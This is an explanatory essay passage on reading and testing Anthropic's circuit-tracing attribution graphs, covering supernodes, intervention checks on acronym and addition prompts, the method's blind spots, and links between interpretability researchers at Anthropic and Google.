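An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another. For a source feature $s$ and a target $t$,

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt, and $h_t$ is the total input to the target. Suppose only two features feed into a third. One has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5, and the other has an activation of 3 and a connection of −0.2. Their edges are 1.0 and −0.6, so the target receives 0.4 and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. This simple addition is possible because the transcoder bypasses the nonlinear step inside each MLP and the team has fixed the attention weights.

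### How a researcher reads the graph

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph accounts for. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so the interface lets a researcher start at the output, follow its strongest edges backward, and open details about a node only when needed.

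When a researcher selects a feature, she sees passages of text that activate it, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and its connections to other features, and then she labels it. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and many in late layers promote particular words, so these are the easiest to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. Because a label has to fit the feature's connections as well as its top examples, she has some protection against the interpretability illusion found in BERT.

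One of the team's examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the small model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researcher can combine the features into a group, or supernode. The simplified graph then has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the right initial in the right position, and all three meet at features for "say DAG".

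Researchers have to form these groups by hand, because none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried was good enough. Grouping features takes a good deal of judgment. In another example, about Michael Jordan's sport, the group labelled with his name includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The team kept it because it played a relevant role on that prompt. That choice is defensible, but readers who see only the diagram can't tell that the group includes this feature.

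### Checking a graph by intervention

A graph predicts the effect of changing one of its nodes. To test a prediction, Ameisen and colleagues return to the original model, reverse the sign of every activation in a supernode, and measure the effect on later features and on the output. Reversing the sign is a stronger change than setting the activations to zero. In the acronym example, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "say DA", as the graph predicted.

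When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the sum. The last-digit path contains a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Combined with an estimate of around 92, this gives 95.

The intermediate feature for "6 and 9" has to exist for a reason that recalls the failure of linear probes on Othello. A feature that reads the two numbers directly has an input of the form $f(x,y)=u(x)+v(y)$ plus a constant. Then

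$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for $1+4$ and $2+3$, at least one term on the right must also exceed the feature's threshold. The feature will therefore respond to $1+3$ or $2+4$ as well, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. The model needs intermediate features for particular combinations of digits.

When the team suppressed the feature for the final 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98. Its estimate of the answer's size was intact, and 9 plus 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 in 59 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The team warns against reading too much into such numbers. The interventions are much better evidence for the separation into two kinds of path than for a complete account of how the model finds each digit.

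The team could also check their labels for addition features by plotting a feature's activity for every pair of two-digit numbers, on a grid with one number on each axis. A diagonal stripe means that the feature depends on the sum, and a repeating pattern means that it depends on final digits. The plot describes the feature completely for these problems. Using these plots, the team found many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text examples. For instance, they had first labeled a "6 and 9" feature as representing sums ending in 5. Nobody can draw such a plot for most features, and the team asks how much worse the labels must be for something as varied as refusals.

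The standard of proof for these graphs is also looser than for Othello-GPT. The researchers usually change a group of features together, try several ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect. They check only whether the later features move in the predicted direction, although the graph gives more precise predictions. In a broader test, their predictions of a change's effects were reasonably accurate a few layers later but much less accurate many layers later.

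### What the graphs leave out

Because the method fixes the attention weights, it cannot explain why the model attended to one word instead of another, even when that is what needs explaining. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose answer B, 1945. The graph traced the choice to a feature for the token after "(b)" but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to find features for "correct answer" by other means.

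Error nodes create a second gap, since they influence other nodes but have no explanation. When the team gave the model a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the team could not trace why the model refused. A graph also omits inactive features by default, even if the model's answer depends on something having switched them off.

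Features may also be narrower than their labels. The team found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no feature that was active on all of them. A feature that looks like a general "say 'during'" feature on one prompt is therefore probably more specific.

Reading the graphs is slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* estimates that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work. Ameisen and colleagues consider managing this mental load a fundamental problem for interpretability and hope that better visualization tools will help. They tested whether predictions made from a graph held true in the model. They did not test whether two researchers given the same graph would group its nodes alike or interpret it the same way, which visualization researchers would know how to study.

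In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let others make and inspect these graphs, and Neuronpedia hosts the interface. The library, *circuit-tracer*, uses the same display as the original research and lets people set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Several groups can now examine the same graphs, which makes it practical to compare readers.

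### Different ideas of success

Each display could pass its own test but fail the other's. People might find a dashboard clear and helpful even if "education" is a poor name for the direction it controls. A graph might predict every intervention correctly but be useless to people who don't have several hours to study it.

The dashboard's causal claim is easier to test because its makers had to show only that moving a control changes the answers in roughly the right way. Ameisen and colleagues make claims about many intermediate steps, so they need many interventions, but they can expect their expert readers to know that labels are provisional. A member of the public who sees "lower class" beside a bar has no list of training examples to inspect and no reason to suspect that the label is wrong. A display for users therefore needs better-validated labels than one for researchers, even though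 it contains far fewer of them.

Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability have moved toward practical tests. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained why his team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now prefers problems with objective measures of progress that bear on specific safety goals. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognizes that it is being evaluated, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. His team's approach is now closer to that of the dashboard's designers, who also needed only a few directions that worked. Nanda's measures, however, concern what a method can do for safety researchers. Viégas argued in *AI Dashboard Design*, an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop on interventions in December 2024, that interpretability can make networks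 safer and more effective only if it is accessible to lay users as well as experts.

### People and papers in common

At least one researcher, Adam Pearce, moved from Google to Anthropic. At Google, he worked on the 2021 studies of BERT and AlphaZero. In August 2023 he was first author, with Ghandeharioun, Wattenberg and others, of *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, an interactive article on PAIR's website. It examined why small networks sometimes switch abruptly from memorizing their training data to solving the task in general. By March 2025 he was one of eight core contributors to *Circuit Tracing*, which lists Anthropic as its only affiliation.

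Olah and Shan Carter, one of the Embedding Projector's designers, are also on that author list. The team that produced the graph interface thus included people with long experience of interactive graphics, though the list doesn't show who designed the interface.

Wattenberg has worked with both groups. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues thank him, Nanda and the probing researcher Yonatan Belinkov for reviewing an early version of the paper. He also co-wrote the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Nanda and researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research and other organizations. *Circuit Tracing* recommends the survey as an introduction to the field. According to Wattenberg's biography at the Berkman Klein Center, PAIR is part of Google DeepMind, where Nanda's team also works.

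Researchers in the two areas cite each other's work selectively. The dashboard essays cite Anthropic's research on sparse autoencoders and on how models learn from context, but Chen and colleagues used probes for four attributes they had chosen in advance and did not trace the circuits behind them. The related-work discussion in *Circuit Tracing* covers case studies of what models do and methods for finding features and circuits, and it briefly mentions probing. It has no section on interface design or on studies of how people use explanations.
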